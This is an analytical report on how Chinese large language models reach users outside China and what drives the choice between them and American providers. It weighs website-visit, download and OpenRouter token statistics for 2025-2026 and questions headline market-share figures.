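# Adoption of Chinese AI models outside China, and what drives the choice between domestic and foreign providers

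## How a model made in one country comes to be used in another

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or other output in response to a request. Companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of the most capable ones, so most users elsewhere rely on a foreign developer. Since early 2025 they have had a real choice about which country that developer comes from. A model counts here as Chinese or American according to where its developer has its headquarters, regardless of where the computers running it are. Estimates of how many users have chosen a Chinese model vary widely, in large part because a model can reach a foreign user in several ways, and each way shows up in different statistics, or in none.

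### Tokens, APIs and weights

Models process text in chunks called tokens, often parts of words, and the industry measures and prices most use by the token. The user sends prompt tokens, and the model returns completion tokens. A question typed into a chatbot may take a few dozen tokens. A request to fix software often includes long stretches of its code, and *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that such requests routinely exceeded 20,000 prompt tokens. Token counts therefore give far more weight to programmers and automated software than to people chatting, so a country's share of tokens is not a reliable measure of its share of users.

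People mostly use AI models through an app or a website, either free or for a flat monthly subscription. Software uses an API, an interface for sending requests to a model, and usage is billed by the token, with separate prices for input and output. A business that wants models from several developers can open an account with each, or use a router, a service that offers many competing models through a single API. The best known is OpenRouter, an American company that in 2025 offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* puts OpenRouter's cut at roughly 5%. OpenRouter publishes weekly usage figures, which few others in the industry do, so many articles about Chinese AI cite them.

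A model's weights are the numbers that are set during training and determine its output. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a licensed partner controls, and users can only send it requests. Journalists often call open-weight models "open source", though many specialists reserve that term for models whose training data and code are also public, and few developers release all of these. An open-weight model's licence determines how people may use it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that Alibaba restricted some versions of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 to research, while its Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, both from 2025, came with standard software licences that allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute them.

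### Four routes to a foreign user

The most visible route is the developer's own app or website. When someone in Brazil asks a question in Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, the question goes to computers that Moonshot controls. Moonshot can read it, charge for the answer and close the account. It also needs enough computing capacity to serve its users. In the week after Moonshot released a new model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, the app was downloaded an estimated 930,000 times or more (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models come from*). Moonshot then temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because demand had nearly reached its capacity.

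A business can instead connect its own software to the developer's API. The developer still runs the model and receives the data, which may now include the business's customer records. The business pays for each request.

Open weights let others run a model without involving its developer. A cloud company in Frankfurt or Virginia can act as the host, loading DeepSeek's weights onto its own machines and selling access to them. A bank or a ministry can also run the model for its own use, which is called self-hosting. In both cases DeepSeek receives no requests and, under a permissive licence, no money, and it cannot recall the copies. Self-hosting is less practical for larger models. R1 has 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and needs a server full of specialised chips. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds that about three quarters of downloads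 are of much smaller models, with under ten billion parameters.

Finally, a foreign user may use a Chinese model through another model or product. A company can train the downloaded weights further to make a derivative, or put them in a product under its own name. Cursor, an American maker of AI coding software, turned out in March 2026 to have based its latest release on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, so its customers could have been using a Chinese model without knowing it. In Japan, six of the ten best models from domestic companies are built on DeepSeek or Qwen, according to a Nikkei ranking cited in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026). A Chinese model can also be used to prepare another model's training data, as when Japan's National Institute of Informatics used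 Qwen to organise the data for LLM-jp, a Japanese model project.

| Route | Who runs the computers | Who can see the data | Who gets paid | Who can cut off access | What records it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app or website | The developer | The developer | The developer, if the user subscribes | The developer; governments at either end | Website visits, app downloads |
| Developer's API | The developer | The developer and any router | The developer and any router | The developer, the router; governments at either end | Router tokens; otherwise only the developer's accounts |
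| Open weights at a third-party host | The host | The host and any router | The host and any router | The host, the router; their governments | Router tokens; otherwise only the host's accounts |
| Open weights, self-hosted | The user, on owned or rented machines | The user | Suppliers of chips or cloud space | The cloud supplier, if there is one; the user's own government | Downloads, roughly |
| Product or derivative | Its maker, or a host the maker hires | The maker and its host | The maker | The maker, its host; their governments | Published derivatives; otherwise chance disclosures |

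Real cases are less clear-cut than the table suggests. A product's maker may build on the developer's API instead of downloaded weights, in which case customers' data goes to the developer, and customers usually have no way to tell. OpenRouter, which routes requests to different providers, logs the model and the provider separately because a request for a DeepSeek model can run on DeepSeek's own machines or on those of an unrelated host. A count of tokens by model therefore shows which models people picked, but not who saw the data or who was paid.

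A foreign user can reach a closed model through the developer's app, its API, a licensed partner or a product built on top of these, all of which require the continued permission of the developer and its government. In mid-2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Fable and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic, and they stayed offline for more than two weeks. An outage like this would not have affected a customer running downloaded weights on its own machines.

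### The developers

Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. The best known are DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, and the technology group Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Other startups that publish weights include Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM series; MiniMax; and StepFun. Among the big established companies, Tencent, Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan release open weights. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, defended closed models for years, then opened its Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. A company that publishes weights may still keep some models closed, as Baidu has with some of its flagships.

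Alibaba has its own cloud business and releases its Qwen models in many sizes, including very small ones that hobbyists and automated systems download constantly. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power, and each concentrates on a single large flagship model. As a result, Qwen is far ahead in downloads while DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter, so which Chinese developer leads depends on the measure used.

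In the United States, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) keep their frontier models closed. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its day. OpenAI and Google also release smaller open models. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google offers the Gemma family. Meta's Llama was for a time the default choice for open weights, and several Chinese laboratories built their early models on it. The chipmaker Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family. Outside the United States and China, the most prominent developer is Mistral, in Paris, which also publishes weights.

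Accounts of the spread of Chinese models usually start with DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, one that works through intermediate steps before giving an answer, and its quality at low cost alarmed investors so much that Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. In late July 2025 total downloads of Chinese open-weight models passed those of American ones on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing weights, by Lambert and Brand's count. Chinese models then overtook American ones on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 February 2026, processing 4.12 trillion tokens against 2.94 trillion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US*. They later lost that lead for a time, since Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) counted a thirtieth consecutive week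 in front by 22 November, which dates the unbroken run from the end of April. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, came out in July 2026, and *AI モデルのコモディティ化は進むのか* (田邉, 2026), a paper from the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo, places it close to the best American models on some tests. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that by October 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter were DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, StepFun's Step 5 and Tencent's Hy4, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in eighth place.

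### What the 15% figure counts

In January 2026 Nikkei reported that Chinese companies' generative AI had grown from about 1% to about 15% of the world market in the year to November 2025. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, repeated the figure on 26 January as "global market share". A day later, *Chinese open-source AI models gain global market share* (Aliyeva, 2026) repeated it for readers in Azerbaijan. Neither article explains whether the 15% is a share of users, revenue, requests or something else.

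Nikkei's figure is most likely a share of tokens on OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues, a team from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had published a study of the platform's traffic the month before. In their data, Chinese open-weight models start from a weekly share as low as 1.2% in late 2024, and the data end in November 2025, the month Nikkei's figure refers to. The study also found that programming and technology made up 39% of the tokens that Chinese open-weight models processed. In TrendForce's version of Nikkei's report, "around 40%" of Chinese companies' AI models serve advanced tasks such as programming and design. That looks like the same statistic, with a share of tokens misreported as a share of models. The evidence is circumstantial because neither secondhand account of Nikkei's report names its data source, but no other published dataset fits so many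 of the details.

If that is right, the 15% covers the traffic of one router, whose customers are largely programmers and enthusiasts. It leaves out everyone who used ChatGPT or DeepSeek in a browser, every company connected directly to a developer's API, and all self-hosting. It also leaves out most use inside China, which a share of the world market should include.

Most AI traffic does not pass through OpenRouter. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, puts OpenRouter's traffic at about three trillion tokens a day. Google alone handled about 14 trillion a day through its APIs in the last quarter of 2025, and OpenAI handled about 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025. Fifteen percent of OpenRouter's three trillion is less than half a trillion, or about 3% of Google's API traffic. OpenRouter has since grown about tenfold, to 210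 trillion tokens a week in late November 2026, so these proportions apply only to the earlier period.

Even on OpenRouter, 15% is only one of several possible figures for the Chinese share. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of all tokens over the year to November 2025 and reached nearly 30% in their best weeks. IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) gave that peak as their share of the "working" AI market, one day after TrendForce published the 15%. Lambert and Brand counted only the ten most used open models each month, excluding closed models such as Claude and Gemini, and found a share of 72.7% for January 2026. These figures can all be correct because they are shares of different totals, but a reader who sees one described only as "China's share of the AI market" cannot tell which total was used.

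Better data from OpenRouter would not fix this, because use through the other routes is measured in other units. Wang and Siler-Evans's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, counted visits to chatbot websites from 135 countries. That captures ordinary people's use well, but, as Conversable Economist's *US China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) notes, it misses any organisation that downloads a model and runs it. Download counts include that organisation but leave out visitors to chatbot websites. Suppose a hospital group in Indonesia downloads Qwen once and runs it for 10,000 staff, while a student in Jakarta opens ChatGPT every day for a month without paying. The hospital group adds one download to the Chinese total, but no website visits, OpenRouter tokens or revenue for Alibaba. The student adds about thirty visits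 to the American total and nothing to the other measures. Whether Indonesia leans Chinese or American therefore depends on whether one is interested in people, computing work, money or dependence, and anyone calculating a single percentage must first choose one of these.

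## Chatbot use by the public, country by country

In a RAND study, Wang and Siler-Evans compared chatbot use across countries by adding up monthly website visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese services from April 2024 to August 2025. They took their figures from Similarweb, which tracks web traffic through a sample of devices around the world. Each service had to come from a major company, have a model among the top 100 on Hugging Face and draw more than a million visits a month. Services from all other countries together had only 0.15% of the traffic.

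Total visits rose from 2.4 billion a month to nearly 8.2 billion. Chinese services received about 3% of visits at the end of 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and visits to Chinese services rose from 136 million in December to 763 million in February, or 13% of the total. Other Chinese chatbots also kept growing, so DeepSeek's growth did not come only from taking their users. By August the Chinese share had fallen to about 6%, because visits to Chinese sites had dropped while visits to American ones continued to grow.

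The Chinese share rose in all 135 countries, but by very different amounts. In the United States it rose from 0.4% in 2024 to 4.4% in 2025, and in Yemen from 5.1% to 35.3%. In 2025 the Chinese share exceeded 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11 of those. The largest gains were in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America, and the smallest were mostly in Europe, Australia, East Asia and South Asia.

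These worldwide percentages overstate foreign adoption because China is one of the 135 countries. In January 2026, 33.5% of DeepSeek's web traffic came from China, according to *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a ranking from Andreessen Horowitz (Moore, 2026). If the same proportion held for all Chinese services in August 2025, they had about 4% of visits outside China, compared with 6% worldwide. The real figure was probably lower, because the other Chinese chatbots, such as ByteDance's Doubao, depend more on users in China than DeepSeek does.

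### What website visits leave out

Website data exclude self-hosting, APIs and mobile apps. Leaving out self-hosting understates the Chinese share by an unknown amount, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed.

Including API use could raise or lower the Chinese share, depending on whether it is measured in tokens or revenue. Chinese models had about 16% of OpenRouter's tokens in August 2025, compared with 6% of website visits, so adding API tokens would probably raise the Chinese share. Adding API revenue might lower it, since American developers charge several times as much per token. Neither change matters much for measuring what the general public uses.

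Apps matter more. Wang and Siler-Evans treat them as a meaningful but modest part of the total, noting that about 15% of Claude's monthly users came through its mobile app. Later data suggest that apps account for much more. The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market where ChatGPT leads* reports that the average ChatGPT user had about 20 sessions a month on a desktop computer and more than 100 on a phone. DeepSeek ranked fourth among AI websites in January 2026 but only thirteenth among mobile apps. Leaving out apps therefore probably makes Chinese services look more popular outside China than they are. However, by June 2025 people had installed DeepSeek about a tenth as often as ChatGPT and Gemini combined, which is no worse than its share of website visits. Installs are an imperfect measure of use, though, because many people try an app once and never open it again.

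Inside China the bias runs in the opposite direction, because people there mainly use apps rather than websites. TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) reports that AI apps in China had 499 million monthly users in May 2026, up 85% in a year. Counts of website visits also leave out assistants that come with other products. In many countries where DeepSeek is common, it is the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Similarly, the RAND count includes visits to meta.ai but not use of Meta's assistant inside Meta's own apps.

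Similarweb keeps its sampling methods secret, so outsiders cannot check its estimates. They are likely to be least reliable where there is least traffic to sample, so the 35.3% estimate for Yemen is probably less reliable than the 4.4% estimate for the United States.

### Use in 2026

Figures for 2026 cover either the whole world or a few large countries. They show a big change among American services and little change for DeepSeek. The table combines Similarweb's traffic shares, from The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, with Moore's figures for paying subscribers in the United States.

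| Service | Share of chatbot web traffic, mid-2025 | Share of chatbot web traffic, mid-2026 | Paying US subscribers, January 2026 (Claude = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77.6% | 53.7% | 8 |
| Gemini | 7.3% | 26.7% | 2 |
| Claude | 1.4% | nearly 8% | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 4% | None: the chatbot is free |

ChatGPT's share fell 24 percentage points in a year, while Gemini and Claude together gained about 26. People are willing to try another chatbot, and about a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly web users also use Gemini in the same week. But the users ChatGPT lost went to other American products. Shares can move very quickly. Claude gained 2.9 points in the month to 26 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT drops to 52.7% as Claude triples its AI traffic share*. DeepSeek's entire share in February was only slightly larger, at 3.2%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot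 market but its dominance is slipping*.

Visits to AI websites averaged 9.5 billion a month in the year to May 2026, up 70% on the year before, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. At that growth rate, a fall in DeepSeek's share from 6% to 4% leaves its number of visits roughly unchanged.

DeepSeek's 4% is also not directly comparable with RAND's 6%, which covers thirteen Chinese services. Rankings like these often omit Chinese services other than DeepSeek. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), for example, excludes Doubao, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. These other services are much bigger than such lists suggest, though mostly because of users in China. In the August 2025 edition of the Andreessen Horowitz ranking, Doubao was the fourth most used AI app in the world, Alibaba's assistant Quark was ninth among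 websites and Kimi was seventeenth.

American products also lead in the app data. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users across web and mobile in early 2026, and its app had 2.5 times as many monthly users as Gemini's. Fortune (2026) cites the data firm Apptopia, which estimated that ChatGPT had 45.3% of the chatbot app market, Gemini 25.2% and xAI's Grok 15.2%, leaving about 14% for all other chatbots, Chinese and American. Kimi's 930,000 downloads in the week after the K3 release were roughly 1% of the 85 million or so AI app downloads in an average week over the year to May 2026.

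Subscription figures are scarcer, and Moore's figures cover only the United States. The number of people paying for Gemini and Claude there more than tripled in a year but remained far below the number paying for ChatGPT. South Korea has the second-largest number of ChatGPT subscribers. DeepSeek's chatbot has no paid version, so it brings in no subscription revenue.

### Price, language and embassies

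Wang and Siler-Evans considered three explanations for the pattern they found in 2025, and concluded that none of them explains it.

Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that price influences most people's choice of chatbot. Chinese developers charged a sixth to a quarter as much as American ones for API use, but most people never see that difference, because all the leading chatbots have a free version. About 98% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing.

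That argument does not account for the limits on free versions, which may make price matter even to people who have never paid for a chatbot. In July 2025 ChatGPT allowed 25 free messages an hour, Grok ten every two hours and Claude ten every five hours. The study lists no such limit for DeepSeek. A student who reaches the limit has to wait, pay or switch to another chatbot, and paying is harder in a country where a monthly subscription costs several days' wages and few people have a credit card. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's popularity in poorer countries to its being free and requiring no card.

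The study compared how many languages each developer says its model supports: 119 for Qwen3, 111 for Gemini, 102 for DeepSeek's R1, 15 for Claude and 10 for Kimi. Because Chinese models had largely caught up, Wang and Siler-Evans ruled out language as an explanation. They acknowledge that these counts don't measure how well a model handles each language, and quality does appear to matter. On South Korea's university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Microsoft considers this improvement one of the main reasons AI use has grown rapidly in the country. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) makes a similar case for Japan.

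By the second quarter of 2026, 40.6% of working-age South Koreans used AI, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), up from 25.9% in the first half of 2025. Chatbots' better Korean contributed to this growth, but it is hard to say how much, because government policy and a craze for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli also contributed. Still, South Koreans use DeepSeek very little, as one would expect if a chatbot's fluency mattered more than the number of languages it supports.

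To examine the role of diplomacy, Wang and Siler-Evans searched embassy websites for announcements of cooperation on AI. They found 401 from Chinese embassies and 304 from American ones between 2015 and May 2025. By 2024 the Chinese announcements had involved 113 countries and the American ones 91. They doubt that people choosing a free chatbot take any notice of an embassy. They are probably right, but they did not check whether Chinese chatbots had a higher share of use in countries with more Chinese announcements, although they had the data to do so. They also gave a lecture the same weight as a major agreement between governments.

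All three tests are weak because they compare China with the United States, while the pattern to be explained is a difference between user countries. Finding that Chinese models are cheaper, or support about as many languages, cannot explain why they are eight times as popular in Yemen as in the United States.

### Income per head

Wang and Siler-Evans compared user countries by income. In 2025, the Chinese share of visits tended to be higher in countries with lower gross domestic product per head (r = −0.25). A correlation of −1 would mean that the share fell in a straight line as income rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. If income and the Chinese share were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007).

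A country's income is probably related to how popular Chinese chatbots are there, but so weakly that knowing a country is poor helps little in guessing their popularity. Income statistically accounts for about 6% of the variation (the square of the correlation), and the rest comes from other things, including errors in the traffic estimates. With somewhat more than a hundred countries in the data, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.4.

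In 2024 there was no detectable correlation between a country's income and its use of Chinese chatbots (r = −0.04, p = 0.66). Hardly anyone outside China and Hong Kong used one that year, so there were almost no differences between countries for income to explain. R1 may have appealed especially to poorer countries, but the lack of a correlation in 2024 is weak evidence for that.

The correlation remained after the researchers controlled for each country's Chinese share in 2024 and its political freedom. They did not control for how easily people could use American services or how many owned a Chinese phone. Either could produce a link with income even if income itself had no effect. The data also describe countries rather than individuals, so they are equally consistent with poorer people choosing DeepSeek because it is free and with well-off students in poor countries choosing it for some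 other reason. Since each country counts once, the result doesn't show how many people are involved.

### Was performance the barrier?

Wang and Siler-Evans set aside price, language and diplomacy as explanations and infer that weaker performance had been holding Chinese services back. On their account, few foreigners used these services until R1 came close enough to the best American models, and then people everywhere tried them. They are more tentative in places, and at one point they describe what drives users' choices as an open question.

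Chinese services gained share in all 135 countries within months of R1's release, and few causes act on so many countries at once. A better model could be one, but so could worldwide publicity, which may have led many people to visit DeepSeek out of curiosity. Curiosity would also explain why so many left again. By mid-2025 DeepSeek's web traffic was more than 40% below its February peak, and its mobile use had fallen by 22%, according to BusinessGhana's *Google and Grok are catching up to ChatGPT*. The decline could also fit the performance explanation if American products had improved in the meantime. ChatGPT's new image generator, for example, brought it a surge of visitors in March 2025. Visit counts cannot settle which explanation is right.

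The following year provides a better test. DeepSeek's share of chatbot traffic was lower in mid-2026 than a year earlier, even though by February 2026 Chinese models were good enough that developers on OpenRouter used them more than American ones. This suggests that performance was not the main thing keeping the public away. DeepSeek probably needed a competitive model to attract a large foreign audience at all, but having one was not enough to win over people who already had a free American chatbot they liked.

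Performance explains even less of the difference between countries, because R1 was the same model in Yemen as in the United States. Its quality may have varied with the user's language, but hardly enough to produce an eightfold difference in share, and access to the alternatives varied far more.

### Where people have a free choice

Microsoft's January 2026 report has the most detailed estimates of DeepSeek's share by country. It puts the share at 43% in Russia, 49% in Cuba, 56% in Belarus and 89% in China itself. It also lists Iran as a country of strong adoption. American services are restricted or hard to reach in all five countries. Sanctions have limited access to American AI tools in Russia since 2022, and OpenAI ended its service in China in July 2024. DeepSeek's share in such countries is high mostly because ChatGPT is absent. Belarus and Cuba also have relatively few AI users of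 any kind, so DeepSeek's high share there amounts to relatively few people.

These estimates are more useful for ranking countries than as actual market shares. Microsoft bases them on anonymous usage data from its own products, adjusted for the devices and internet access in each country. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method, acknowledges that Microsoft's customers may not be typical. The figure of 89% for DeepSeek in China looks wrong, because Doubao and Kimi led the Chinese market in Andreessen Horowitz's January 2026 data. The two sources can be reconciled only if Microsoft's calculation leaves out most Chinese rivals. The Russian figure may have a similar problem, because DeepSeek shares that market with two domestic assistants. One of them, Alice, is built into the Yandex browser, which had 71 million monthly users.

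Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells its own assistant, Copilot, has invested heavily in OpenAI, and would benefit if governments responded to Chinese competition by supporting American products. The Financial Times headline on the report, *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026), is a stronger claim than the data support. In January 2026 ChatGPT led in India, Brazil, Japan, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, where people could use either American or Chinese chatbots. India and Brazil are developing countries, so lower income alone does not lead people to a Chinese service.

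Africa is harder to classify. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use there is two to four times as high as in other regions. If DeepSeek's share is about 5% elsewhere, its share in Africa would be 10% to 20%, a substantial minority. Microsoft attributes the higher use to the free chatbot and to promotion by Huawei and other Chinese companies, including deals to build DeepSeek into telephone operators' services. Where DeepSeek is already on the phone and ChatGPT is a separate download, people can choose either, but DeepSeek takes less effort to use. The RAND data contain no information on phones, so they cannot show how much of the Chinese share in Africa comes from DeepSeek already being on them.

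In the second quarter of 2026, 16.2% of working-age people in the Global South used AI, compared with 28.8% in the Global North. Most people who have yet to choose a chatbot therefore live in the regions where DeepSeek has done best, and many of them will first try whichever one is free and already installed.

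## Developers' API use: tokens and money

Software developers pay for models by the token and can usually switch between them with a small code change. Most public data on their choices come from OpenRouter. Its customers now send more than half of their tokens to Chinese models, but they probably still spend most of their money on American ones.

### The 100-trillion-token study

Aubakirova and colleagues examined more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, most of it from the 13 months to November 2025. They used logs that recorded the time of each request, the model, the company running it and the number of tokens, but they never saw the text. To find out what people used the models for, OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts. The token counts cover the whole platform, but the classified sample included only customers who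 had agreed to share data in return for a discount, so the figures on tasks may lean towards customers who care about price.

The study assigned customers to regions by billing location, because internet addresses are often imprecise or anonymised. An engineer in Jakarta whose employer pays from California therefore counts as North American. Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to about 31% over the period, and North America accounted for less than half in most weeks. The study reports spending by region and tokens by model but does not combine the two. It therefore cannot show whether customers in Asia chose Chinese models more often than customers in Europe did.

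In an average week, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 13% of tokens, open-weight models from other countries for 13.7%, and closed models from outside China for about 70%. The remaining share, roughly 3%, may have gone to closed Chinese models, which would make the total Chinese share slightly higher than the 13% that people usually quote.

DeepSeek processed 14.4 trillion tokens in the study period and Qwen 5.6 trillion, more than any other developers of open-weight models. But role-play and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's. Few software companies, then, were using DeepSeek to replace Claude in 2025.

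### The weekly figures in 2026

None of the nine most used models on OpenRouter in the week of 1 December 2025 was Chinese, according to *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026), an article from the Shanghai business outlet Yicai. Chinese models did have users then, as the study shows, but their traffic was spread over many models that each ranked too low to make the list. Most of the weekly figures for 2026 also cover only the top nine or ten models, so they can exaggerate how suddenly Chinese models gained traffic.

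CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the February overtaking as a lead in "global token usage", although the data covered only OpenRouter. MiniMax's M2.5 was the most used model that week, with about 1.7 trillion tokens, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with about 1 trillion. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* gives Nikkei's own count of OpenRouter traffic. In that count, Chinese models processed fewer than half as many tokens as American ones at the start of 2026, overtook them several times after February, and reached 25 trillion in the last week of June, which was 78% more than the American total and about 64% of the two combined.

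The table's figures for later weeks come from 华侨网's *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026) for August, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* for September, and 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026) for December. The minimum Chinese share assumes that no model outside the list was Chinese.

| Week ending (2026) | All tokens, trillions | Chinese models on the list | American models on the list | Minimum Chinese share | Source |
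|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August | 69 | 34.25 | 9.17 | 50% | 华侨网 |
| 13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 48% | Yicai Global |
| 11 October | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 50% | Chu |
| 22 November | 210 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 53% | Yicai Global |
| 29 November | 252 | 165.94 | 18.27 | 66% | 刘 |
| 6 December | 235 | 135.43 | 21.26 | 58% | 央广网 |

Total traffic on OpenRouter tripled between early August and 22 November, but the minimum Chinese share barely moved. The share then jumped to 66% in a week, mainly because of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017. That model processed 100 trillion tokens in the week to 29 November, up 54%, and accounted for about 40% of the platform's traffic. A week later it processed 85.9 trillion, a drop of 14 trillion, which is about twice what all the models on OpenRouter had processed in a week one year earlier.

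Small differences in method can also change the reported ratio. For the week to 29 November, 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍；DeepSeek连续六周位居第一，腾讯混元冲进前二*, reported that Chinese models had 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones. 刘 put the ratio at 9.1 for the same week. Both articles give the same Chinese total, but 刘's ratio is lower because 刘 included one more American model, counting ten models in all to 宋's nine.

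### How much do American companies use Chinese models?

OpenRouter has also given journalists figures for its American business customers, which are especially useful because they should exclude most customers in China.

Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of American companies' tokens in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%, according to CNBC figures that Quartz (2026) reported in early July. The average for the 12 months before February was 11%, according to CNBC's wording in Human Progress. Given the low start, the share must have averaged around 16% between July 2025 and early February 2026, so American companies had begun to take up Chinese models well before the February jump. Their 11% average is close to the 13% that Aubakirova and colleagues found for all customers over a slightly earlier year, so American companies do not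 seem to have been much more reluctant than other customers on the platform.

Later in July the reported figures were higher:

- Bloomberg gave a share of "roughly 60%", according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).
- The financial site GuruFocus, also cited by eWeek, gave 63% for the first week of July.
- The investor Mark Minevich gave a record 58% for mid-July (Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*).

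The CNBC and Bloomberg figures are compatible if the share rose quickly after CNBC's data ended, and Bloomberg's 60% is probably the 58% rounded up. GuruFocus's 63% does not fit, because 58% could not have been a record in mid-July if the share had been higher a week or two before. GuruFocus may have used the share for all customers, which Minevich puts at more than 60%. The share for American companies was therefore most plausibly about 5% in early 2025, 16% in the second half of that year, 30% to 46% from February to June 2026, and just under 60% in mid-July.

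Part of the July rise may have come from giveaways. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra both became available for free in July, and that the platform's total traffic then rose by about 150% in one week. If so, most of the extra traffic soon disappeared. Chinese and American models together processed about 39 trillion tokens in the last week of June, and a 150% rise from there would give nearly 100 trillion, but their total for the week to 2 August was only about 57 trillion.

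KrASIA's headline says that American companies' use of Chinese models soared in June, when export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline, but the article's token counts cover all OpenRouter customers, not just American companies. The controls may have sped up adoption, but they cannot explain why Chinese models' share had already been above 30% for four months.

### One week in November

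In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and accounted for 111.16 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and accounted for 19.21 trillion. Models outside the published ranking accounted for the remaining 80 trillion or so, about 38% of the total.

Based on the nine-model ranking, the Chinese share could be anywhere from 53% (111.16 ÷ 210), if none of the 80 trillion tokens went to Chinese models, to about 91% (191 ÷ 210), if all of them did. A week later, 刘 put the Chinese models' total for the same week at 114.86 trillion, evidently after counting one more model, which raises the minimum to 55%.

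The true share was probably in the lower half of the range. Each unlisted model had fewer tokens than the model in ninth place, so the 80 trillion tokens must have been spread over at least 20 models. American companies seem to get much of their traffic from models in this group. In the week to 6 December, OpenAI and Google received 39% of all text requests on OpenRouter, according to 央广网, while all the American models in the top ten, including Anthropic's, had 9% of tokens.

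Customers used 5.8 times as many tokens on the six Chinese models as on the American ones (111.16 ÷ 19.21). Spending on the two groups would therefore be equal if the American models cost 5.8 times as much per token on average, and higher on the American models if they cost more than that.

One of the three American models was free, however. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026) names the three as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and 宋 lists the free version of Nemotron in ninth place. It must have had fewer tokens than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came eighth with 4.07 trillion, according to *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026). The two paid American models therefore had at least 15 trillion tokens. For developers to have spent as much on them as on the Chinese models, their average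 price would have had to be up to 7.3 times the Chinese average.

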